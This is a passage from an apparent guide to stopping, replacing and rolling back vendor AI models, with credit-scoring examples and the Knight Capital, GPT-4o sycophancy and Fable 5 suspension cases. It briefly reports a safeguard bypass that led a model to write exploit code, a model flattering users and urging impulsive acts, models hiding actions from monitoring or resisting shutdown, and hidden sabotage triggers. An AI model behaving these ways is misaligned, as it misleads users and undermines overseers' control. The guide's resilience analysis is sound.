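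| Stage | Minutes | Decisions made meanwhile | Decisions saved by halving the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 40 | 800 | 400 |
| Deciding | 15 | 300 | 150 |
| Acting | 5 | 100 | 50 |

Switching instantly would prevent only 100 decisions by the faulty model, while noticing the fault in half the time would prevent 400. Deciding to stop the model is probably the cheapest stage to shorten. A duty manager with a written trigger and the authority to stop the model alone might need 5 minutes instead of 15, which would prevent 200 decisions at almost no cost.

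Acting takes so little time here only because the lender controls the switch. If the lender had to wait two hours for a vendor engineer, the model would make 2,400 decisions during that stage alone, and that stage would be the first to shorten.

### Setting the triggers

The checkout lender can notice faults sooner by counting refusals in blocks of 400 applications, which arrive in 20 minutes. If it normally refuses 20 percent of applicants, it expects 80 refusals per block. It could set the alarm at 108 refusals, which chance alone would trigger about once a month. If a fault raised the refusal rate to 30 percent, the first full block after the fault began would trigger the alarm about nine times in ten. That block would end 20 to 40 minutes after the fault began, so the lender would usually notice within about half an hour.

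Smaller blocks would finish sooner, but chance would affect their results more. With blocks of 100, the lender would have to accept many more false alarms or miss more moderate faults. The lender also needs a matching alarm for too few refusals, because a score that runs too low leads the lender to make bad loans.

A gross fault needs a faster trigger. With a 20 percent refusal rate, ten refusals in a row would occur by chance less than once a year at this volume, assuming applicants are independent of one another. A fault that refused everyone would produce ten in a row in 30 seconds. The lender can let its software stop the score on that signal and call the duty manager afterwards.

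The European Commission's trading regulation already requires this type of automatic stop. After an algorithm repeats a strategy a preset number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of the event. ESMA adds that a limit doesn't count as a "hard block" if a trader can override it. By the same reasoning, a sales manager at the lender should not be able to switch the score back on after an automatic stop.

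Morgan Lewis describes contracts that may require the vendor to detect outputs outside the expected range and pause the model, even if it is technically "available". This clause is worth having in addition to the lender's own alarm, because the vendor may see a fault across all its customers before any one of them does.

With these triggers, the checkout lender might notice a moderate fault in 30 minutes, decide in 5 and act in 1, which would leave 720 decisions to review instead of 1,200. After an incident, the lender can measure the real figure by finding the first faulty decision and the last decision that used the score in its log. The last decision is a better endpoint than the moment someone pressed the switch, because a queue or a forgotten server might keep using the score for another six minutes, which the log would show.

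### What takes over

Ordering a stop is much easier when there is another way to make the decisions. The checkout lender has four main fallbacks, which differ in how many applications they can handle and whom they harm.

| Fallback | Capacity | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | All 1,200 an hour | Rules use few facts, so they refuse some good borrowers and accept some bad ones |
| Loan officers | 60 an hour, with ten officers taking ten minutes each | Long waits, and less consistent decisions as officers tire |
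| Second model | All 1,200 an hour | New errors, and perhaps the same ones if it uses the same data |
| No service | None | No wrong decisions, but people go without credit or borrow elsewhere on worse terms |

Combining these fallbacks usually does less harm than relying on any one of them. Suppose the lender uses rules to approve small loans for people with clean credit records, but not to refuse anyone, and this settles 500 applications an hour. The ten officers handle another 60, starting with the most urgent, and the remaining 640 wait. After a three-hour stop, 1,920 people would be waiting. The officers would need 32 hours to clear that backlog by hand, so the lender would have to send most of it through the repaired model. This plan is tolerable for an afternoon, but for a week-long stop the lender would need broader rules or a second model.

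The cause of the stop also limits the choice of what can replace the model. When a credit bureau sends wrong data, rules and a second model that use the same data will make similar mistakes, and only officers who check other evidence can avoid them. Two vendors may also use the same developer's language model to read bank statements, so a fault in it would affect both. The lender can check for this by asking each vendor to name its suppliers.

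While a model works well, the staff and skills needed to take over from it tend to disappear. A lender that has not needed its loan officers for two years will be tempted to move them to other work, and those who stay will get out of practice. Hospitals face the same temptation with radiologists. Firms that list people as their fallback should count how many competent staff are on duty on an ordinary night and have them decide a sample of cases without the model every month.

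A second model also needs its own threshold and regular calibration checks. Running it in shadow on a small share of applications throughout the year would test both the connection and the calibration. This costs money every month, so it suits a lender for which a day without the model would be very expensive.

### What a rollback needs

Returning to an approved version after a bad update works only if everything around that version is compatible with it.

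A lender can return to an earlier version only if the vendor still serves it or the lender holds a copy that runs. The lender also has to restore the threshold it used with that version. Suppose version 4 returns scores a tenth higher than version 3, and the lender raised its threshold from 8 to 8.8 percent to match. If it goes back to version 3 and leaves the threshold at 8.8 percent, it will accept people who score between 8 and 8.8 percent, whom it used to refuse. The lender also has to restore the prompts, filters and any score corrections it used with the earlier version.

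Returning to an earlier model also requires inputs that match it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the example of temperature, the randomness setting. The version of the company's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects that setting, while earlier versions reject it only for newer models. Suppose the lender's vendor ran an old model at temperature zero to sort bank statements, then moved to a new model and the new API version together. If the vendor restored only the old model, requests that included the temperature setting would fail, and requests without it would run at the default temperature, so the same statement might get different categories on different days. The vendor would have to restore the old API version as well.

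Stored data can cause similar trouble. If version 4 introduced a category for income from delivery apps, version 3 won't recognise it in applications that version 4 has already processed. The lender should restart those applications from the original documents.

Returning to an earlier version is easier if the lender saves each approved version as a package containing the identifier, threshold, correction, prompts, filters and input format, so that one instruction restores everything. The lender should then rerun a file of stored applications on the old version every few weeks. If the decisions no longer match those recorded at approval, something in the package or around it has changed.

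### Knight Capital's failed repair

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order against an American broker, describes a rollback that staff attempted under pressure. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings. The failure involved ordinary trading software on Knight's own servers, but a mismatch between old code and new inputs can do the same damage in a vendor's model.

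In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that sent orders to the market. The code reused a flag, a marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that recognised when an order was complete and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. The eighth server therefore kept sending new orders for customers whose original orders it had already filled.

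Knight's staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Orders still arrived with the flag, and without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

The staff had restored the old code but not the old inputs. A lender could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If version 3 reads the code "2" in an employment field as "unemployed" and version 4 reads it as "retired", a rollback that changes only the model will treat every retired person as unemployed.

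If Knight had disconnected the servers first, the failed repair would have done no harm, because none of them could have sent an order. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. For a lender, this means stopping use of the score, starting the fallback, and testing the old version on stored applications before using it for real decisions.

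Knight might also have prevented the losses altogether. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named Power Peg in an error message. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The number of alarms a system sends is therefore a poor measure of how quickly a fault will be noticed, which depends on whether an alarm reaches someone who knows what to do with it.

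### A rollback only the vendor could perform

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline of the update's withdrawal.

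The company watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Users had the faulty version, or a patched form of it, for about four days after the release was complete.

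A company whose staff used ChatGPT could tell them to stop or to choose another model, but it could not restore the earlier GPT-4o because OpenAI held that version and controlled which one ChatGPT used. Customers also had little warning that they might need to act, because OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it proactively.

The prompt change shows that a vendor may be able to reduce harm before it completes a rollback. But such a patch creates another version that nobody has fully tested. If the lender's vendor offers one, the lender should keep the fallback running until the patched model has passed a replay. It should also expect that, for a time, some servers will run the old version and others the new one.

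### When the old version retires

Rollback, already slow, becomes impossible once the earlier model is retired. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to a retired model return an error. A vendor that spends 30 of those 60 days testing the replacement has at most 30 left to go back. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, is due to retire on 22 January 2027. A vendor that switches to its successor on 1 January will have three weeks to find any fault that would make it want to switch back.

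The retirement date also depends on who hosts the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform that hosts several developers' models, listed the same model until 10 September, 143 days later. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gives the date as 23 August, with access limited to existing customers until then. AWS also continued to serve a model from the developer Cohere for 11 months after Cohere had withdrawn it.

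A vendor could have used the later dates to keep the option of returning to Claude 3 Haiku, but only with advance preparation. It would have needed an existing account with the host, because new customers usually can't start using a model that is about to be retired. It would also have needed to repeat its tests on that host, since hosts can apply different filters and settings to the same model.

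An earlier model version may become unavailable ahead of schedule if the vendor doesn't use it. According to HKU SPACE's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle*, a customer might lose access to a model in its final phase after 15 days without calling it. The Chinese edition of AWS's own guide, *模型生命周期*, confirms that long disuse can end access but gives no number of days in its general description. A vendor that tests its old version once a month could find that the version is no longer available when a fault occurs. A small automatic test every week would avoid this.

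When a vendor builds on another company's model, that model's retirement can also cause an unplanned stop. Make, whose customers build automated workflows, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using either of two Claude models would fail after that date unless they chose a replacement. A lender that missed such a notice would learn whether its fallback worked only when the model stopped. The same would happen if a vendor or a government cut off the model without notice.

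### Escrow and local copies

Escrow, the deposit of the vendor's software with a third party, offers some protection if the vendor stops operating. It does little to help a lender reverse a bad update quickly, because the usual grounds for release, such as insolvency or the end of support, may take days or weeks to establish, and the lender then has to build a working system from the deposit.

For a credit score, the deposit would have to contain the weights, the code that prepares the inputs, the settings for each approved version, and instructions that someone outside the vendor can follow, because source code alone would not reproduce the score. The vendor also can't deposit components it doesn't own. If a closed language model sorts the bank statements, the model's developer is unlikely to hand over the weights, so the lender would receive a score with one of its inputs missing. The vendor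 could solve this by also building and depositing a simpler version that works without bank statements.

Building the model from a deposit is the only way to know whether the deposit works. The lender can ask for an independent engineer to do this once a year and score 300 stored applications. If the results don't match the vendor's live service, or if the engineer needs the vendor's help, the deposit is incomplete.

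A ready-to-run local copy is more useful in an emergency. The vendor might install the last approved version on the lender's server, encrypted, with a licence to use it for 90 days after a stop. This is technically easy for a conventional credit-scoring model, which is small enough to run on an ordinary server. The vendor will worry about copying and may charge for the extra support. A large language model needs expensive hardware, and the lender could hold a copy only if the developer releases the weights.

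A local copy also becomes outdated, so the lender has to keep its inputs compatible, check its calibration and decide what to do about security holes found since it was made. The copy must also run without an online licence check. For a small lender, a short set of tested rules and two competent loan officers will probably be better value. For a lender that makes 1,200 decisions an hour, a local copy may be the only fallback that can handle the full volume with a known error rate.

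### A drill

The European Commission's trading regulation requires firms to review and test their continuity arrangements every year, and to test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach one another outside trading hours. A lender could rehearse stopping the model every quarter and rehearse the rollback after each new version. ESMA treats a change to kill-switch logic or alert triggers as a reason to consider retesting, so the lender should also run a drill whenever it changes its kill switch.

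The vendor's tests are not enough, because the vendor can simulate its own model but can't check whether the lender's letters stop or whether the lender's duty manager answers the phone. The FCA found that trading firms using other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation testing.

The drill below suits the checkout lender. During the first five steps, nobody may use the vendor's console or call its staff.

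| Step | What happens | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An analyst feeds a day of altered scores into a copy of the monitoring system | An alarm reaches the duty manager within 40 minutes of the first altered score |
| Decide | The duty manager, who doesn't know when the drill will begin, applies the written trigger | The decision takes no more than 5 minutes and nobody else has to agree |
| Stop | The duty manager uses the lender's own switch on live traffic at a quiet hour | The log shows no decision based on the score more than 1 minute later |
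| Hold | Staff trace every application that was in progress | Each has a status and a responsible person, and no letter or payment based on the score has left since the hold |
| Fall back | Rules and officers decide live applications for an hour | They handle the planned number, and a sample of their decisions meets the lender's limits |
| Roll back | The vendor or the lender restores the previous version in a test system | It takes less than 4 hours, and 300 stored applications get the decisions recorded at approval, within normal variation |
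| Restart | The risk head approves a return to the current version for one applicant in ten | The threshold, prompts and correction all belong to that version |
| Clean up | Staff search the live systems for test records and settings | None remain |

The lender has to rehearse the stop on live traffic because a test system may lack a forgotten connection that keeps the score in use. This affects real applicants, so the lender should do it at an hour when few people apply and have a loan officer review anyone who fares worse under the fallback. The lender can rehearse the rollback in a test system, where a mistake like Knight's would harm nobody.

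Another incident at Knight is a reason to make cleaning up a separate step. In October 2011 the company used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and one of its trading desks was still using those data by mistake when the market opened on Monday. The SEC put the loss at nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist but did not examine more broadly whether it could block erroneous orders from other systems.

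A lender that fails a step should fix the cause and repeat the drill within a month, with a different duty manager if possible, and keep the results with its change records. If the rollback fails because the vendor no longer serves the old version, repeating the drill won't help. The lender has to get a copy of that version, find a second model or enlarge the fallback, and it should take the rollback out of its emergency plan until it has done so.

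## When the vendor or a government switches the model off

A firm can also lose access to a model through a decision it had no part in. On Tuesday, 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two forms of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it for defensive cybersecurity. By Friday night, Anthropic was disabling both for all customers.

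### The loss of Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The directive used export controls, the rules on who may receive sensitive American technology, to bar foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

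In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got its last answer just before 9:58 pm Eastern and an error at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Willison had quoted Anthropic's announcement at 9:01, so a customer who read it then had about an hour to prepare. Other customers may have lost access at other times.

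The directive followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Whoever was right, customers could not have predicted the directive from their own tests, because the model was still doing their work properly.

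Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, and was due to return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms later. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back sooner, after the government approved their access on 26 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that there were more than 100 of these organisations.

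### What customers could have prepared

A notice clause would have helped very little, because Anthropic had only a few hours. A second host, which can be useful when a vendor retires a model, wouldn't have helped either, because this order applied to the model wherever it ran.

The best protection was an older model that still worked. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so a firm that tests each new model for 30 days would still have been testing it and would have lost only that work. A firm that had switched immediately could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic recommended in its error message, if it had kept its prompts and settings for that model.

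The firm's software also had to recognise that the model had been switched off. Willison's script received error 404, the standard code for "not found". A program that treats every error as a brief network fault would have kept retrying all weekend. If the lender's vendor had used Fable 5 to sort bank statements, and its software had recorded each failed reading as "no gambling payments", some applicants' scores would have fallen and the lender would have approved people it normally refuses.

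The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to establish the nationality of their AI users. Records of users' nationality would not have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June, because Anthropic had no system that could use them. They might help under a similar future order if the vendor had already set up a separate service for verified users.

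### A restored model needs fresh approval

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead.

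Suppose a software company sends 1,000 code changes a day to Fable 5 for review, and the share rerouted to Opus 4.8 rises from 2 to 5 percent. Opus 4.8 now reviews 50 changes a day instead of 20. If the company has never tested Opus 4.8 on this work, it doesn't know how good those 50 reviews are.

The company should therefore run its usual approval tests on the restored model, count how many cases go to the other model, and judge that model's answers separately. It should also keep live work on the fallback until someone approves the return. A program that had retried Fable 5 every minute since 12 June would have switched back to it on 1 July without anyone's approval.

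The terms of access had changed too. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) explains that from 8 July subscribers had to pay for Fable 5 with usage credits, and that the model wouldn't work on accounts without credits activated. A firm could have passed every technical test in the first week and then lost the model again in the second because it had not activated credits.

### The Pentagon's fear of a remote switch

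The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The formal designation followed in early March.

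*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the government's reasons. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote on 2 March that the company could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. On 17 March he declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would do so before or during one.

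Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in a sworn statement that once Anthropic supplies a model to the department or its main contractor, it can't access, alter or shut down that copy or see what the military asks it. The copy does not change by itself. Updating it means replacing it with a newly trained model, which the cloud providers and the department test before they approve it for use. This was the company's own evidence, but it concerned systems that the government controlled and could inspect, and the government did not rebut it.

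In his next declaration, on 24 March, Michael dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only the risk in updates. The government later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It feared that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a new version before delivering it. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company.

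Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. The statute covers covert sabotage by an "adversary", and she found that openly stating terms in negotiations was nothing like that. She added that the department could still choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government under a different statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt"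 the company's noble intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive or deceptive acts, because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage".

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

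The National Law Review article warns that the ruling could reach ordinary software companies. A supplier that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government access, and one that can push updates could "manipulate" its product. The court did not decide such a case, but nearly every vendor of a hosted model can do both, so vendors that want government work have a new reason to give up those powers.

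### Which facts would settle the question

In April, the D.C. Circuit's scheduling order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) directed both sides to address whether and how Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery. A customer that runs a model on its own network can test most of this directly.

| Claim | Test | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs without the vendor | Cut a test copy off from all outside networks for a month and set its clock forward a year | The copy stops or its answers change |
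| The vendor can't reach the model | List every account and connection, then ask the vendor's engineers to try to get in | They succeed, or a connection has no explanation |
| The model doesn't change | Compute a hash of the weights, prompts and filters at delivery and every day afterwards | The hash changes without an approved update |
| Nobody can install an unapproved version | Have the vendor submit one to a test system | The version goes live |

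The clock test matters because a licence with an expiry date can stop a program with no outside connection. If the model runs in a commercial cloud, the customer should repeat the second test with the cloud company's engineers, who could probably switch off the machines even if the vendor couldn't.

A model that passed all four tests could still refuse to do a job, because its developer can train it to refuse before delivery. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this, and nothing in the court's record suggests malice. Customers can find such refusals by trying the model on their real tasks before relying on it.

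Hidden sabotage in a new version is much harder to rule out. A clean run of 3,000 test requests would prove little, because a saboteur would choose a trigger no tester would think of, such as the name of a real operation. Judge Neomi Rao had this difficulty in mind when she called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same doubt applies to every developer's models. A customer that holds its own copy can at least decline the update and keep the version it knows.

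With a hosted model, the customer can skip the tests and assume that the vendor can stop it, as Fable 5's users found out.

### A bill that would require a switch

After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in July as H.R. 9917, would create such a process.

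The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It imposes duties only on companies that operate such a system or a product containing one, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. That would include the largest developers and perhaps cloud companies that resell their models. The lender and its vendor would be far too small to have duties under the bill. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would revise these definitions every year.

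Each covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures, including slowing the service, removing one capability, or switching to a backup or earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

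The Secretary could order a company to act after a "covered incident", but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, a model that hides its actions from monitoring, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

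A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day.

The bill would give customers very little. The company would have to tell them about an order "to the extent practicable", but only after receiving it, and customers could not ask the Secretary to reconsider. The bill probably would not have authorised the Fable 5 order, because Amazon's researchers had only shown a way around the safeguards, and nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a model out of control. It would not have prevented that order either, since it leaves export controls as they are. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

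### Whether anyone else should hold the switch

A customer has good reasons to want a model that nobody can stop remotely. The customer answers for the service and knows the consequences of a failure, such as delayed loans or a military unit left without information it was relying on. An outsider who can switch the model off can use that power as leverage in a dispute over price or policy, and a thief who steals the vendor's credentials can switch it off too. Joel Thayer (2026) makes the military version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. He objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a mission-critical model reserves control over lawful uses.

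The public argument for an off switch starts with the harm a model can do to people who are not customers. If a model helps criminals break into hospitals, the firm that profits from it may be the least willing to stop it, or may not know what the model is doing. A vendor can stop a hosted model for thousands of customers at once, while an official who had to contact each customer would be far too slow. It may be impossible to recall a copy that the vendor cannot control.

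The strength of the public's case depends mainly on what the model can do. A faulty credit score harms the lender's applicants, but a regulator can order the lender to stop using it, so the vendor doesn't need a remote switch. The case for an outside switch is much stronger for a model that can find and exploit flaws in other people's computers, because it threatens people who have no dealings with its customers. The power to switch a model off is also less dangerous if the grounds for using it are public, a court can review each order soon afterwards, and officials have to consider a partial stop first. The bill includes some of these safeguards, but a company would lose at least a few days of service before anyone independent reviewed the order.

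The two demands could soon conflict. Anthropic defended itself against the Pentagon by saying it could not switch off the military's copies. The bill doesn't specify whether its shutdown duty covers copies on a customer's own network. If the Secretary decided that it did, Anthropic would have to build the switch that the Pentagon said it feared. For military copies, it would make more sense to give the switch to officials outside the unit that uses the model.

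### When one customer loses access

A vendor can also cut off a single customer, as Anthropic did to OpenAI in 2025 under its clause on competing products. OpenAI could fall back on its own models, but most customers don't have any. A vendor may also revoke access for security reasons. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House complained that Mythos had reached a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. According to a source close to Anthropic, the entity was a global telecom company, and Anthropic revoked its access without any threat of export controls.

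Sometimes a firm replaces a model because of pressure from its own customers. After the February announcements, one of Anthropic's partners switched from Claude to a competitor's model to keep serving a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, although Claude had not failed and Anthropic had not withdrawn it.

The lender can lose access because of someone else's misconduct. Suppose its vendor serves 100 lenders through one account with the developer of the language model, and one lender uses the bank-statement reader to help build a rival model. If the developer suspends the account, the other 99 lose the reader too. The vendor can reduce this risk by giving each lender a separate account or key, so that the developer can block only the lender at fault.

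The lender should ask for written reasons and 30 days to correct a breach in its contract before the vendor can cut it off. The vendor will want an exception for urgent security threats, which is reasonable if the exception covers only the activity causing the threat. The vendor should not be able to suspend service immediately over an unpaid invoice that the lender disputes in good faith.

### Planning for a sudden loss

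A second model is useful in an emergency only if it has already passed the lender's approval tests, the lender has a working account for it, and it is still available after the event that removed the first one.

| What happens | Older model, same developer | Same model, another host | Another developer's hosted model | Another developer's open-weight model, run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order withdraws one model | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
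| A government bars the firm from one developer | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| The developer closes the firm's account | Fails | May work, if the terms allow it | Works | Works |
| An order forbids a whole class of models | Fails if it is in that class | Fails | Fails if it is in that class | Runs, but may be illegal |

The older model is the cheapest choice and would have been enough in June, but it would not have helped Pentagon contractors in March, because the ban covered all of Anthropic's products. Another developer's model protects against both events. The lender should reserve enough capacity, since many other customers may move to the same few alternatives at the same time.

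Whether a second model is worth the money depends on what an outage costs. Suppose a lender loses $4,000 for each day without its bank-statement reader, and a second model costs $15,000 a year to test and maintain. A 19-day outage would cost $76,000, so the second model pays for itself if the chance of such an outage is above about 20 percent a year. For a lender that loses $40,000 a day, the threshold is about 2 percent.

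Wind-down terms, such as the transition period that DORA requires for critical functions, help when the vendor chooses to leave or falls out with its customer. During their negotiations, Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude. Trump's directive gave the department six months to phase it out, whereas Fable 5's users had a few hours.

When an order takes effect immediately, the vendor can't lawfully keep its promise of six months' service, so the contract should also list what the vendor can still do. It can tell customers within the hour, keep its permitted models running, and return customers' stored prompts and logs. It can stop charging for the missing model, waive minimum spending commitments, and let customers leave without a penalty after, say, ten days. It can also give them time to test a restored model before they have to use it. McCann quotes a company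 founder who advises customers to plan a second model into the contract, which could mean that the vendor keeps one ready and pays for it.

An American order could also cover the lender's second American developer, and a foreign developer is subject to its own government. The lender's vendor can limit the damage by keeping the simpler version of the score, which works without bank statements, ready to run and not only in escrow. That version would rank applicants less well, but it would keep working if every language model became unavailable at once.

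## Limiting the vendor's access and proving who changed what

Vendor staff have to log in to a model to keep it running, and an engineer who can log in to repair a credit-scoring model can usually change it too. The lender therefore has to decide what the vendor's staff may access, for which tasks and for how long. It also needs records of who changed what.

### What the vendor needs to reach

The lender can start by giving the vendor no access to an installed model, then add what each task requires. With a hosted score, the vendor already holds the model and receives every application, so the lender can only try to limit which vendor employees see or alter them.

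| Item | Task that needs it | Access that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Live configuration, such as prompts, filters and routing | Releasing an approved change, repairing a fault | Reading at any time; writing for one release only |
| Model files | Installing a new version | Adding a version, but not overwriting an old one |
| Inputs | Finding out why an application got a strange score | Copies of a few applications, without names or account numbers |
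| Outcome data | Recalibrating or retraining | A monthly file of scores, versions and repayments |
| Logs | Tracing errors and slow responses | Reading, but not editing or deleting |

The vendor can recalibrate the score from a monthly file instead of logging in to the lender's loan database, and the lender then knows exactly what it has handed over. Inputs are harder to limit, because a bank statement can identify someone by their employer, rent and pharmacy even without a name. When the vendor needs a statement to investigate a fault, the lender can often send a copy with the names, dates and amounts altered, after checking that the fault still appears.

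Nobody should be able to both change the configuration and edit the log, because an engineer with both permissions could change a prompt and then delete the entry that records it.

### Controls on access

Each vendor engineer needs a named account. If five people share a login called "support", the log can't show which of them made a change.

A vendor engineer's account should open for one task and then close. The engineer gives a reason, the lender's security head approves it, and the login works on one system for two hours. If 12 engineers had permanent access, a thief who stole their passwords would have more than 105,000 account-hours a year to use them. If the engineers instead opened 100 two-hour sessions a year in total, the accounts would be live for 200 hours, and the thief would also need somebody's approval.

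The engineer who writes a change should not be able to release it. A colleague should review the change and operate the release tool, so that two people have a chance to catch a mistake and a deliberately harmful change would need an accomplice.

The lender can also hold the encryption key for its stored data and withdraw it if the two companies have a dispute. But an applicant's data, such as income, are normally readable in the computer's memory while the model uses them to calculate a score. The key also does not stop an engineer from changing the model.

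A recorded session captures the commands an engineer typed and what the system returned. Recordings have to be stored where the engineer can't edit them, and someone at the lender has to look at a few each month. They may contain applicants' data, so they need protection too.

An engineer repairing a fault at 3 a.m. may find nobody awake to approve access, so the companies can keep an emergency login, often called a break-glass account. Using it alerts both companies immediately. The login expires after a few hours, and the security head reviews the session on the next working day. If engineers use it every week, the ordinary approval process is probably too slow.

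| Control | Model on the lender's servers | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Named accounts | Lender creates and closes them | Vendor does; lender can ask for the list |
| Access for one task | Lender opens each session | Only if the vendor offers customers an approval step |
| Separate writer and releaser | Lender's staff can do the release | Vendor arranges it; lender sees evidence at most |
| Firm-held keys | Yes | Often for stored data, rarely for data in use |
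| Recorded sessions | Lender records them | Vendor records them; a summary is more realistic than the recording, which may show other customers' data |
| Emergency login | Lender keeps it sealed | Vendor keeps it; lender can require notice and a report |

Some large cloud companies offer an approval step for their support engineers, but a small vendor may not. So when the vendor hosts the score, the lender can't enforce most of these controls itself and has to rely on the vendor's promises.

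### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office's Horizon system shows what can happen when a supplier has powerful access and keeps poor records of it. Horizon was accounting software, not AI. The Court of Appeal explained in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) that Horizon, run by its supplier Fujitsu, calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a branch had less, the subpostmaster who ran it had to make up the difference. The Post Office treated shortfalls as dishonesty or at best carelessness, and it prosecuted people based on Horizon's figures.

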